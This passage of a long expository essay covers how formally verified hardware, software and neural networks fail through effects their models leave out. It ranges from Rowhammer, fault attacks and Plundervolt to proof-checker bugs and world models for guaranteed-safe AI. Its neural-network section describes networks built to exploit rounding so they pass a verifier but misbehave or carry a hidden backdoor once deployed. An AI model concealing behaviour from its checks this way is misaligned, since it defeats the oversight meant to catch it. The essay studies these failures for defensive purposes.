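The user supplies the radius as a parameter, and the theorem holds for any value. Lean cannot check whether that value is large enough for the actual chip. If it is too small, the first hypothesis is false and the guarantee does not apply to that chip.

For years most people assumed that only immediate neighbours were at risk. Kim and colleagues had found most errors in rows whose numbers differed by one from the hammered row. They also found smaller groups at differences of three and seven, which they attributed to the way manufacturers number rows. They wrote that they could not completely rule out effects at a greater distance, but defences such as TRR were designed to protect only immediate neighbours.

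*Half-Double* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an empty guard row may not protect the data behind it. Suppose that row 12 holds protected data, row 11 is the guard row, and an attacker activates row 10 many times. Target Row Refresh (TRR) detects this and refreshes row 11. But a refresh is also an activation, so it disturbs row 12. The refreshes are too few to flip bits in row 12 on their own, and the direct disturbance from row 10 is too weak, but together they are enough. The stronger version of the attack hammers row 14 at the same time.

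Kogler and colleagues separated the effects on a DDR4 module with refresh switched off, using 32 victim rows.

| Rows accessed | Number of accesses | Victim rows with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the victim only | 36,000 | 32 |
| Two away only | 4,000,000 | 1 |
| Two away, with 256 accesses next to the victim | 950,272 | 32 |

Only about 950,000 accesses fit into a normal refresh interval, so hammering from two rows away would not work by itself. The 256 accesses in the last row of the table represent TRR's refreshes. Without TRR, there would have been no reason to access the guard row.

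The effect varies a lot between chips. Of three DDR4 modules, one was vulnerable at the normal refresh rate, one only at half that rate, and one not at all. One laptop had dozens of times as many bit flips as another of the same model. On laptops of this model, whose memory had both TRR and error correction, the full attack took less than 45 minutes on average and gave an ordinary program control of the whole system. The attack also used Spectre to test corrupted page-table entries with transient accesses, because the operating system might have stopped the attacker's program if it had accessed them normally.

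More guard rows would restore the theorem's first two hypotheses, but they take up memory. If every row in use needs protection, one guard row between neighbours leaves half the memory for data, and two leave a third. Berger and Naseredini acknowledge that finding out how many are necessary means measuring each device, because manufacturers do not publish the layout of rows and chips may remap them internally. Kim and colleagues had already noted that manufacturers replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere on the chip, so two rows with distant numbers may be physical neighbours. A test that finds no flips three rows away shows only that the patterns tried caused none. Google announced Half-Double seven years after the first Rowhammer paper.

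### Heating a Java machine's memory

Rowhammer flips bits in a working memory chip through ordinary reads. An attacker who can get near the hardware can inject faults by cruder means. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, heated memory chips with a lamp to cause errors.

In one fault-injection attack, researchers targeted the Java virtual machine, which runs untrusted programs in the same address space as its own trusted code. Before running a program, the virtual machine checks the types of all the program's data so that the program cannot forge a pointer to memory it shouldn't reach. Other researchers had proved Java's type system sound, with machine-checked proofs for parts of the language, but all the proofs assumed that the computer executes its instructions faithfully.

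The attack program is well typed and passes the check. It creates one object of a class A and a great many of a class B, and sets almost every field in all of them to point to the A object, at address x. Then it rereads the fields until one of them has changed. If bit i of a pointer flips, the pointer becomes

x ⊕ 2ⁱ.

Each object takes up about 1,024 (2¹⁰) bytes, so a flip in bit 10 or above usually moves the pointer to the start of a different object, which is almost certainly a B. The program then has a pointer of type A to an object of type B. A flip in bits 2 to 9 moves the pointer by less than the size of an object. When the program follows the moved pointer to fetch a pointer to a B, it probably gets one of the many pointers to the A instead.

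In both cases, the program ends up with two pointers of different types to the same object. The program defines class A with an integer field where class B has a pointer, so it can write any number into the integer, read it back as a pointer, and write to that address. This lets it overwrite anything in the virtual machine, including the object that enforces security rules.

A flip in any of 26 of a pointer's 32 bits was usable, and about 70 per cent of single-bit errors in the program's memory would let the attack succeed. Govindavajhala and Appel also flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's memory, in software, 3,032 times. They took over IBM's virtual machine in a fraction p = 0.329 of the trials, and something crashed in about q = 0.132. In the remaining trials nothing happened, and a real attacker could wait for the next error. His chance of winning before a crash is therefore

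p / (p + q) = 0.329 / 0.461 ≈ 0.71.

To produce real memory errors, the researchers opened a desktop computer and put a 50-watt spotlight about two centimetres from the memory chips. Between 80 and 100 °C, the chips began to make isolated errors. A successful attack took about a minute of heating. In about 15 trials against IBM's virtual machine, the attack succeeded at roughly the predicted rate of 71 per cent, and it also worked on Sun's. The test conditions were not realistic. A real attacker would have to heat the memory from outside the case, and in early attempts the researchers caused so many errors that they ruined the operating system on the disk.

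An earlier study had estimated that a random error in the code of ssh, a remote login program, had about a 0.1 per cent chance of compromising its security. The chance rises to 70 per cent when the attacker chooses the program. Engineers often accept a small rate of random faults because most are harmless, but that reasoning fails when an attacker has arranged the memory so that most faults are harmful. Govindavajhala and Appel recommended error-correcting memory and software that disables untrusted programs or shuts the machine down when it detects a burst of errors.

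### One faulty RSA signature

A fault can also help an attacker who only sees a device's output. In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published the best-known example, an attack on RSA, a widely used signature scheme. DeMillo and Lipton were two of the three critics of program verification from 1979.

An RSA key consists of a public exponent e, a private exponent d and a public number N, which is the product of two secret primes. The signature on a message M is s = Mᵈ mod N, the remainder when Mᵈ is divided by N. Anyone can check it by testing whether sᵉ mod N equals M. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the attack can be shown with small numbers, such as N = 55 = 5 × 11, e = 3 and d = 27.

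To save time, many programs compute the signature separately for each prime and combine the results. For M = 2, dividing 2²⁷ by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, and dividing it by 11 leaves 7. The signature is 18, the only number from 0 to 54 with both remainders. It passes the check, since 18³ = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2.

Now suppose that a fault disturbs the second half of the computation, which gives 8 instead of 7. The combined result is then 8, which leaves 3 on division by 5 and 8 on division by 11. The attacker raises this faulty signature to the public exponent and subtracts the message:

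8³ − 2 = 510.

The half for 5 was correct, so 510 is divisible by 5. The half for 11 was wrong, and 510 is not divisible by 11. The greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is therefore 5, and the attacker has one of the secret primes. Dividing 55 by 5 gives the other, and from the two he can compute d. With real keys, nobody knows how to factor N in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but finding a greatest common divisor takes a fraction of a second. (The original attack compared a faulty signature with a correct one. Arjen Lenstra noticed that the faulty one is enough if the attacker knows the message.)

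A proof that the program computes Mᵈ mod N would not protect the device, because the program is correct. The usual defence is for the device to check each signature before releasing it. Here 8³ mod N is 17 instead of 2, so the device would withhold the result. In a model without faults, however, this check provably never fails. A compiler or a programmer tidying the code could then remove it as dead code, like P in Berger and Naseredini's second program. De Millo and Lipton warned in 1979 about designers who would remove safety margins because they trusted a proof.

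### Plundervolt

Some processors let software cause such faults without any equipment. Intel's chips have a register, which the company had not publicly documented, that lets the operating system adjust the processor's voltage. In December 2019, Kit Murdock and colleagues disclosed Plundervolt, an attack that lowers the voltage slightly at the right moment, making some instructions return wrong results while the rest of the machine keeps running.

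Plundervolt mattered because it worked against SGX, an Intel technology that runs a program in a protected area called an enclave. SGX is supposed to keep the enclave's data safe even if the operating system is malicious. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and checks it for tampering, but Plundervolt corrupts a result inside the processor, before it reaches memory. The researchers used faulty multiplications to extract an RSA key from an enclave by the method just described, and they also recovered keys for the AES cipher.

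Plundervolt can undermine a proof of memory safety too. To find an element of an array, a program may multiply its index by the size of an element. If a fault makes the result wrong, correct code can read or write outside the array. Intel responded with updates that disable the voltage control, and a remote user can get confirmation from the processor that it is off. The updates restore the assumption that arithmetic is correct instead of extending the model to cover faults, which is reasonable where the manufacturer can remove the cause.

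### Attacks on the memory bus

SGX is one of several products sold as confidential computing, which keeps a cloud customer's data encrypted in memory so that the company running the server cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that bypassed this protection by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

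Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board for DDR4 memory that cost about $50. The board behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory. Later the attacker flips a switch, and the board redirects some addresses so that the processor reads encrypted data from a location the attacker chose. WireTap on DDR4 and TEE.fail on DDR5 only recorded memory traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted keys that processors use to prove to remote customers that they are genuine. Anyone with such a key can impersonate a protected server.

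These attacks work because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted data. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs, and an old encrypted value still decrypts correctly if someone writes it back to that address. Early versions of SGX kept counters that detected such replays, but Intel dropped them when it extended SGX to much larger memories.

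Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind are outside their threat models, as they had said before. They excluded the memory bus knowingly, since the earlier counters show that their engineers knew about it and could have modelled it. Plundervolt, however, exploited an oversight. SGX's threat model included a malicious operating system, but nobody had considered that the operating system could control the voltage.

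Declaring the limit helps cloud customers less than it helps seL4's users, who can leave an excluded device out of their own machines. Cloud customers can't inspect the server, and the processor's attestation report would look the same with an interposer installed. They have to rely on the provider to keep people away from the hardware, even though they were paying for a service that wouldn't require them to trust the provider.

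## How verified systems have failed in practice

The attacks on caches, predictors and memory cells became famous because they worked, so they don't show how often verified systems fail or what usually causes the failures. A few researchers have instead searched verified software for bugs of any kind. Most of the bugs they found were ordinary mistakes in code, specifications or tools that the proofs did not cover. They found fewer bugs caused by effects the models left out, though partly because few of them looked for such effects.

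### Random tests of C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested eleven compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result under the C standard. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the programs' outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

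CompCert had six such bugs in its front end, the part that first processes the source code, which at the time had no proof. One of them affected this line, in which x is an unsigned number:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The bracketed expression is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, the answer you get by treating −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

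Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory with an instruction whose 16-bit offset field cannot go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit. The error did no damage because the assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the instruction.

The other compilers all had bugs in the middle stage, which optimises the program. Yang and colleagues found none there in CompCert in about six years of processor time. The same project had produced CompCert's front end and optimiser, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result. However, Böhme reports that Kang and colleagues later found a bug in one of the verified analyses, because the specification had missed the case of a program compiled from several source files.

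### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive the failure of one. The protocols that keep these copies consistent are hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them connected with the shim layer, the unverified code that links the verified part to the network and the disk.

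| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network communication | 5 | A duplicated packet made a server replace new data with old |
| Disk operations | 3 | A server that crashed while writing its log could not restart |
| Resource limits | 3 | A server ran out of stack memory while helping another to catch up |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted false programs after the prover had crashed |

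Most of these were mistakes in code that nobody had verified. A few were closer to effects the model left out. The stack overflow happened in code generated from Verdi's verified source. In the proof, a function may call itself any number of times, but a real machine needs some memory for each call. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that may lose or duplicate messages. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if communication behaves as the model describes. They suggested making the code's communication more reliable or adding more of the network's behaviour to the model.

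Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. Users and developers of four comparable unverified systems reported 12 in one year. The researchers warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. One plausible reason they give for the difference is that a verified component can fail only if its programmer makes a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it.

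Jones (2017), in a mailing-list reply headed *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. Eight months of testing might also have removed the protocol bugs, but nobody has run that experiment.

### Professional attackers against verified aircraft

The American defence research agency DARPA came closest to a controlled test in its HACMS programme. It hired a red team of professional penetration testers to attack several vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) that the red team broke into the original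 helicopter within an hour. It took over the quadcopter in several ways, including through its unencrypted radio link.

The researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's flight software, and parts of the helicopter's, in a language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter discards any unauthenticated or malformed message. In the second phase, they put seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground.

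*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a red team with six weeks and the full source code could not break into the first rebuilt quadcopter by radio. In the next round, the team started with full control of a Linux partition that ran beside the verified code on each aircraft's communications computer. It destroyed the camera software in that partition while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or affect the flight. At the end of the programme, the red team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to hack the quadcopter too. DARPA has since announced that the US Air Force will adopt formal methods in its programme for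 the MQ-9 Reaper drone.

The trials provide strong evidence that the rebuilt aircraft were much harder to attack, but less clear evidence about the proofs. The new designs also had encryption, authentication and separate partitions, which would have stopped some of the original attacks even without the proofs. DARPA told everyone to assume that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that required physical access. The red team's task was to take control of the aircraft or disrupt them, so the trials provide little evidence about side channels. Researchers did not disclose Spectre until after the programme had ended.

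### Compression, cryptography and the proof checker in 2026

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof assistant Lean, used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a verified compression library called lean-zip. Its main theorem, given in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), is that compressing and then decompressing any input below a size limit returns exactly the original. In 105 million test runs on generated inputs, no memory errors appeared in the library itself, but the tests exposed a way to make unverified archive code stop responding. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they also exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs. The theorem is about byte arrays as Lean's logic defines them and assumes that the runtime stores them correctly.

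*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that their developers at CE Labs had advertised as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code. One of these involved the order in which different processors store the bytes of a number, and it caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. CE Labs replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, quotes and disputes this statement in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). By April the company had counted sixteen vulnerabilities and attributed some to wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms.

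Kobeissi (2026) also argues in *Verification Facade* that the tool that translates the Rust source into a model for the prover distorts details that matter for security. If he is right, the proofs apply to a slightly different program from the one people run. Neither side is neutral, but even by Kobeissi's first count, more than two thirds of the vulnerabilities were outside the verified code.

The proof checker can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, somebody published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel, the core that checks every proof, and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Within three days a researcher traced the result to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean accepted a bogus proof of that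 theorem because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

Both "proofs" exploited a bug, so they are no reason to think honest Lean proofs are generally wrong. Such exploits matter more when people rely on the checker because they cannot read the proof or do not trust its author. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem has 13 million lines.

### Neural networks verified over the real numbers

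Omitted effects have a much larger part in the failures of verified neural networks. A network classifies an image by multiplying the pixel values by weights, adding the products, and repeating this through many layers. An attacker can often change the result by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Verifiers therefore try to prove that a network is robust around a given image x, so that every sufficiently similar image x′ gets the same label. Let m(x′) be the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. The verifier tries to show that

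m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

The theorem is usually about real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers instead, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and it rounds after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose that a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and −100:

(100 + 0.4) − 100 = 100 − 100 = 0

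(100 − 100) + 0.4 = 0 + 0.4 = 0.4

In the first line, 100.4 has four digits, so the machine rounds it to 100 and loses the 0.4. With real numbers, both orders give 0.4. Hardware typically keeps about 7 or 16 digits, but the same rounding happens with larger numbers. A graphics card also divides long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can change with the card, the software library or the number of images in a batch.

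Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on ordinary trained networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which in principle either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. They changed the brightness of a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, so that m was barely above zero for some permitted image. They then searched near that permitted image and found others, still within the supposedly safe range, that the running network misclassified. Rounding errors in such networks are tiny, so the attack works only where the margin is also tiny, which would be a minor flaw for most purposes.

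Rounding error becomes a serious problem if the attacker designs the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used very large numbers to make rounding errors matter, much as 0.4 is lost beside 100 in the example above. They built networks that were far less robust than the verifier's result indicated. They could also add a backdoor to any network, so that a pattern chosen by the attacker changed the output, and the verifier did not detect it. Slightly perturbing the weights defeated this attack, but they expected that others would be possible.

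Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic too, and can guard against their own rounding errors with interval analysis. They compute a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true real-number result always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, pointed out that the result a deployed machine computes can still fall outside these bounds. For example, a verifier that adds in the second order above gets an interval from 0.4 to 0.4, which contains the true sum, but a deployed machine that adds in the first order gets 0.

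Researchers have built neural networks that exploit the difference between the order of operations a verifier assumes and the order the deployed hardware uses. Such a network can contain a sum whose result depends on the order of addition, and use that result as a switch to behave well in the analysis and badly in use. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

One can repair the model with a sound over-approximation. If a machine adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ in any order, the total rounding error is at most about

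(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. With three digits, u is 0.005, so in the example the bound is 2 × 0.005 × 200.4, or about 2. The verifier would have to allow any result between −1.6 and 2.4, which includes the 0. A network with huge numbers that cancel would then fail verification, as it should. But these allowances accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier would also reject some harmless networks. Checking every order separately is hopeless, since there are over 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed network are significantly harder to compute than guarantees about the ideal one.

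Unlike Rowhammer, rounding is expected hardware behavior that programmers have known about for decades. Researchers left it out of their models because real numbers are easier to reason about. A similar problem arose in differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics. Mironov's attack used floating-point arithmetic to break this protection, according to slides from Lean (2026). The verified library SampCert, which Amazon uses in a commercial service, draws its noise from discrete distributions instead.

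### Looking for omissions before attackers do

A model of confidentiality makes predictions that people can test. If it implies that two runs look the same to an observer, a researcher can carry out both on a real machine and measure them. Any repeatable difference shows that the model has left something out. Oleksenko and colleagues (2022) automated this for commercial processors in *Revizor*, using hardware-software contracts as the models. Their tool works as follows:

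1. It generates a short random program and many random inputs for it.
2. It runs the program on each input in an emulator and records what the contract allows the processor to reveal.
3. It groups together the inputs that have identical records. According to the contract, an attacker cannot distinguish between them.
4. It runs the program on the real chip with each input and measures which parts of the data cache have changed.
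5. If two inputs from one group leave different traces, it swaps their positions in the sequence of tests and tries again, in case an earlier run caused the difference.

Revizor lets researchers test a chip for leaks without knowing how the chip works or what kind of leak to expect. On Intel processors, it rediscovered Spectre and several related leaks, and it found new variants. In one variant, a secret affects how long a division takes, which determines whether a later memory access happens before the processor discards its work. The tests also showed that one Intel chip lets discarded writes affect the cache, which the designers of some published defences had assumed could not happen.

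After each discovery, the researchers can add the leak to the contract and start again, so the tool reports only leaks they don't yet know about. In *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023), Oleksenko and colleagues made the tests up to a hundred times faster and found two new kinds of leak, in string comparison and division. They extended the method to the boundaries between programs, operating systems and virtual machines in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), and reported four new leaks from tests of six processors. In July 2025, AMD issued updates for Transient Scheduler Attacks, its name for a group of leaks that this work had uncovered.

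Revizor can detect only differences in the cache after short programs run. It would miss Hertzbleed, in which the secret affects the processor's clock speed over a long computation, and Rowhammer, because a few hundred instructions are not enough to disturb a memory cell. Even if Revizor finds nothing, the chip may still leak through the cache in a program that Revizor never generated.

Fonseca and colleagues took a similar approach to verified software, testing what its proofs assume. Their toolkit duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. They also checked specifications by deliberately breaking the code. When they changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests, it still passed verification, which showed that the specification had never required this protection. IronFleet's developers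 replied that they already knew this and did not consider it a bug, but they added a warning comment to the source code.

### Limits of the published cases

The three larger studies had little chance of finding the effects that broke Prosper or leaked secrets from seL4. Yang and colleagues compared programs' outputs but not their timing, Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the hardware and the operating system, and DARPA assumed correct hardware. The studies counted few omitted effects, but this is weak evidence that such effects are rare.

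Böhme describes a study by Bognar and colleagues of Sancus and VRASED, two designs for protecting code on small embedded devices that both came with security proofs. The researchers found seven attacker abilities that the formal models left out. They also found nine assumptions, such as that all components use keys of the same size, and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts to break a verified system. HACMS is an exception because DARPA paid people to attack its systems and reported that they had failed. Published cases can also undercount flaws, since criminals have easier targets than verified software, and flaws in a system that few people attack may go unnoticed for a long time.

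Nobody keeps a census of how many verified systems exist, how widely people use them, and how often they fail, so there is no way to calculate their failure rate or the share of failures caused by omitted effects. Even a complete census would count only the effects people already knew about. A 2012 census would have had no entry for Rowhammer, although memory sold that year was vulnerable to it.

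## World models built by AI for safety proofs

The verified systems described so far were all computer systems, and the people who verified them could start from a chip's documentation or its circuit. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs about an AI system's effects on the outside world, for example on a patient or a power grid. These proofs need a formal model of part of that world, and the researchers expect AI to write much of the model.

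### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named this family of proposals and defined it. They argue that testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They want high-risk AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee instead, which requires three components:

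- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model says.

Suppose that an AI helps to run the electricity supply of a town, which gets its power through two lines, A and B. The AI proposes switching off line B for an hour so that engineers can repair it. According to the world model, the town will use between 70 and 90 megawatts during that hour, line A will have to carry all of it, and line A can carry 100 megawatts without overheating. The safety specification requires that no line ever carry more than its limit. The proof is short:

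load on A = demand ≤ 90 < 100.

The verifier checks the proof, and then a gatekeeper, a program between the AI and the switches, lets the command through. If demand could reach 110 megawatts, there would be no proof and the gatekeeper would block the command. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof does not depend on how the AI arrived at its proposal.

A realistic guarantee would usually be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for including doubts about the world model itself. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step every five minutes and ε = 0.0001, the guarantee for a day is

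(1 − 0.0001)²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.97.

The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, proposed a more demanding version in 2023. Simple hardware devices such as sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs based on physics and a way of revealing any failure or tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these parts and verify them by verifying the parts. Dalrymple and colleagues say this is valuable because attackers have already broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, citing a review of Rowhammer. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks in deployed systems with ordinary programs that people can verify. AI could write these programs or extract them from the networks.

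Some of the first proposed targets for safety proofs are fairly narrow, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place. These proofs need a very good model of the machine, but they need to model much less of the outside world than a proof about running a power grid or giving medical advice.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

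| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes specific human-made models seriously enough |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps generated with the help of AI, that human experts have fully audited |
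| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The proof covers every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 have no world model, at level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and at level 5 because the proof does not need any. Without a world model, a specification can only restrict which outputs the AI gives for which inputs. It cannot require that an output harm nobody, because nothing in the proof connects the output to its consequences.

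One system can combine several levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it. The paper has similar scales for specifications, from 0 to 7, and verifiers, from 0 to 10. A system can therefore have a perfect proof, at the top of the verifier scale, about a world model near the bottom of the world-model scale.

### Why the outside world is harder to model than a processor

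In these proposals, the world model serves as M, the model used in software verification. The verifier proves Runs(M) ⊆ P, where P is the safety specification. Runs(S) ⊆ Runs(M) is still a modelling assumption, but S, the real system, now includes the town and its weather. Dalrymple and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a guaranteed safe AI system, under which the world model should cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification. This gives the model's builders a goal, but the verifier cannot check whether they have met it.

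Processor models have been wrong or incomplete even though their developers had a manual to work from. Fox and Myreen could also test their model of ARMv7 against real chips that all follow the same specification. An AI modeling a town would have data sheets for the electrical equipment but none for the town itself, and it could test its model against only that one town.

A chip also has a fixed list of parts, even if the manufacturer keeps it secret. Lau and colleagues could cover unknown timing leaks in their processor because their proof included the whole circuit. But nobody can include everything that might affect a power line, from trees to a strike at the repair company, so modellers have to decide what is relevant before they write the model.

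The components also include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In the example, the range of 70 to 90 megawatts covers what the town's customers might use. A wider range is safer to assume, but it makes fewer plans provable.

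The AI's own actions can also change the environment, whereas a processor's circuit stays the same whatever program runs on it. If the AI announces when it will switch off line B, factories may move their work to the hour before. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a safety record from the first year might not hold in the fifth.

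The difficulty of building a world model depends on the application. In one of the paper's examples, an AI translates programs from C to Rust. The world model consists of restrictions on the program's inputs and assumptions about attackers, so the task is ordinary software verification. In another example, an AI proposes ways of engineering a stable climate, and the world model has to predict how the climate would respond to each intervention.

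### How an AI could build the model

Engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings they know well or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues think building one by hand may be impossible for an AI that deals directly with users, an economy or an ecosystem, so they expect AI to do much of the modelling.

One method is to have a language model write the world model as a program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that this is attractive because the language model writes the program once, and people can then inspect, rerun and verify it separately. For uncertain environments, the language model can write a probabilistic program, which draws random values as it runs. A program for the town might draw a level of demand, calculate the load on each line and report whether any line is over its limit. Running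 it many times gives an estimate of how often a line is overloaded.

Another method is to infer the model from data. Since many theories may fit the same data, the AI should keep a probability for each of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T given data D is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T),

where P(T) is the theory's probability before anyone saw the data and P(D | T) is how strongly it predicted them. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation for realistic problems. Yoshua Bengio, another of the paper's authors, wants to train neural networks to approximate it. The theories can themselves be causal models, in which case the AI is learning which things cause which. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and they would favour theories that the AI can translate into plain language and back with little loss.

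An AI could also formalise what scientists already know. The British research agency ARIA, which funds work on these proposals, lists epidemics, the climate, ecology and the economy as possible subjects. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann notes that the causal structure in these fields is uncertain and that verifiers may have to check a model's consistency instead of its correctness. In 1985, Smith wanted computer scientists to speak of consistency instead of correctness too. A consistent model of an epidemic would be useful but could still be inaccurate.

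### A missing cause and a wrong number

Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that prediction alone is not enough for safety. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer also needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor becomes less reliable, and this depends on what causes what.

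The power line shows the difference. In hot, still weather a line cannot get rid of heat easily, so it can carry less. Suppose that line A's limit falls from 100 to 80 megawatts on hot days, and that the town's operators know this and have always done repairs on cool days. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here it contains two paths:

```
temperature → line B off → load on A → A overheats
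temperature → limit of A → A overheats
```

The AI's world model has no temperature in it. It contains only

```
line B off → load on A → A overheats
```

and a fixed limit of 100 megawatts. On a hot day, line A can overheat while carrying 85 megawatts, and no run of the model includes this.

A cause is missing from a model if it affects something that matters to the specification, the model has no variable for it, and the model's existing variables do not capture its whole effect. The last condition is needed because a model can often leave out a cause safely. For example, if a sensor measured line A's current limit and the model used that measurement, the model would not also need the temperature.

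A wrong parameter is a wrong number in a model that has the right variables and arrows. For example, the model might include temperature but wrongly put the line's limit on hot days at 90 megawatts. An engineer who measured the line on a hot day would find the error and know which number to change. Until then, the verifier could allow for the uncertainty by requiring the plan to be safe for every limit between 70 and 90 megawatts. If the model leaves out temperature, it has no separate limit for hot days to replace with a range.

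In an intermediate case, the model includes both variables but lacks an arrow between them. It might use temperature to predict demand but ignore temperature's effect on the line. The recorded data then at least contain what somebody would need to discover the connection.

More data of the same kind may not reveal a missing cause. Suppose that 30 per cent of days are hot, and that on a hot day demand has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding 80 megawatts during a repair. The town's records contain no overheating during repairs, because every repair was on a cool day. The model predicts these records perfectly, including any that its makers held back for testing. But if the AI schedules repairs without regard to the weather, the probability of overheating is

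P(A overheats | do(B off)) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06,

whereas the records give P(A overheats | B off) = 0. The "do" marks an intervention, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two probabilities differ because temperature used to influence when operators switched off line B, and it does not influence the AI.

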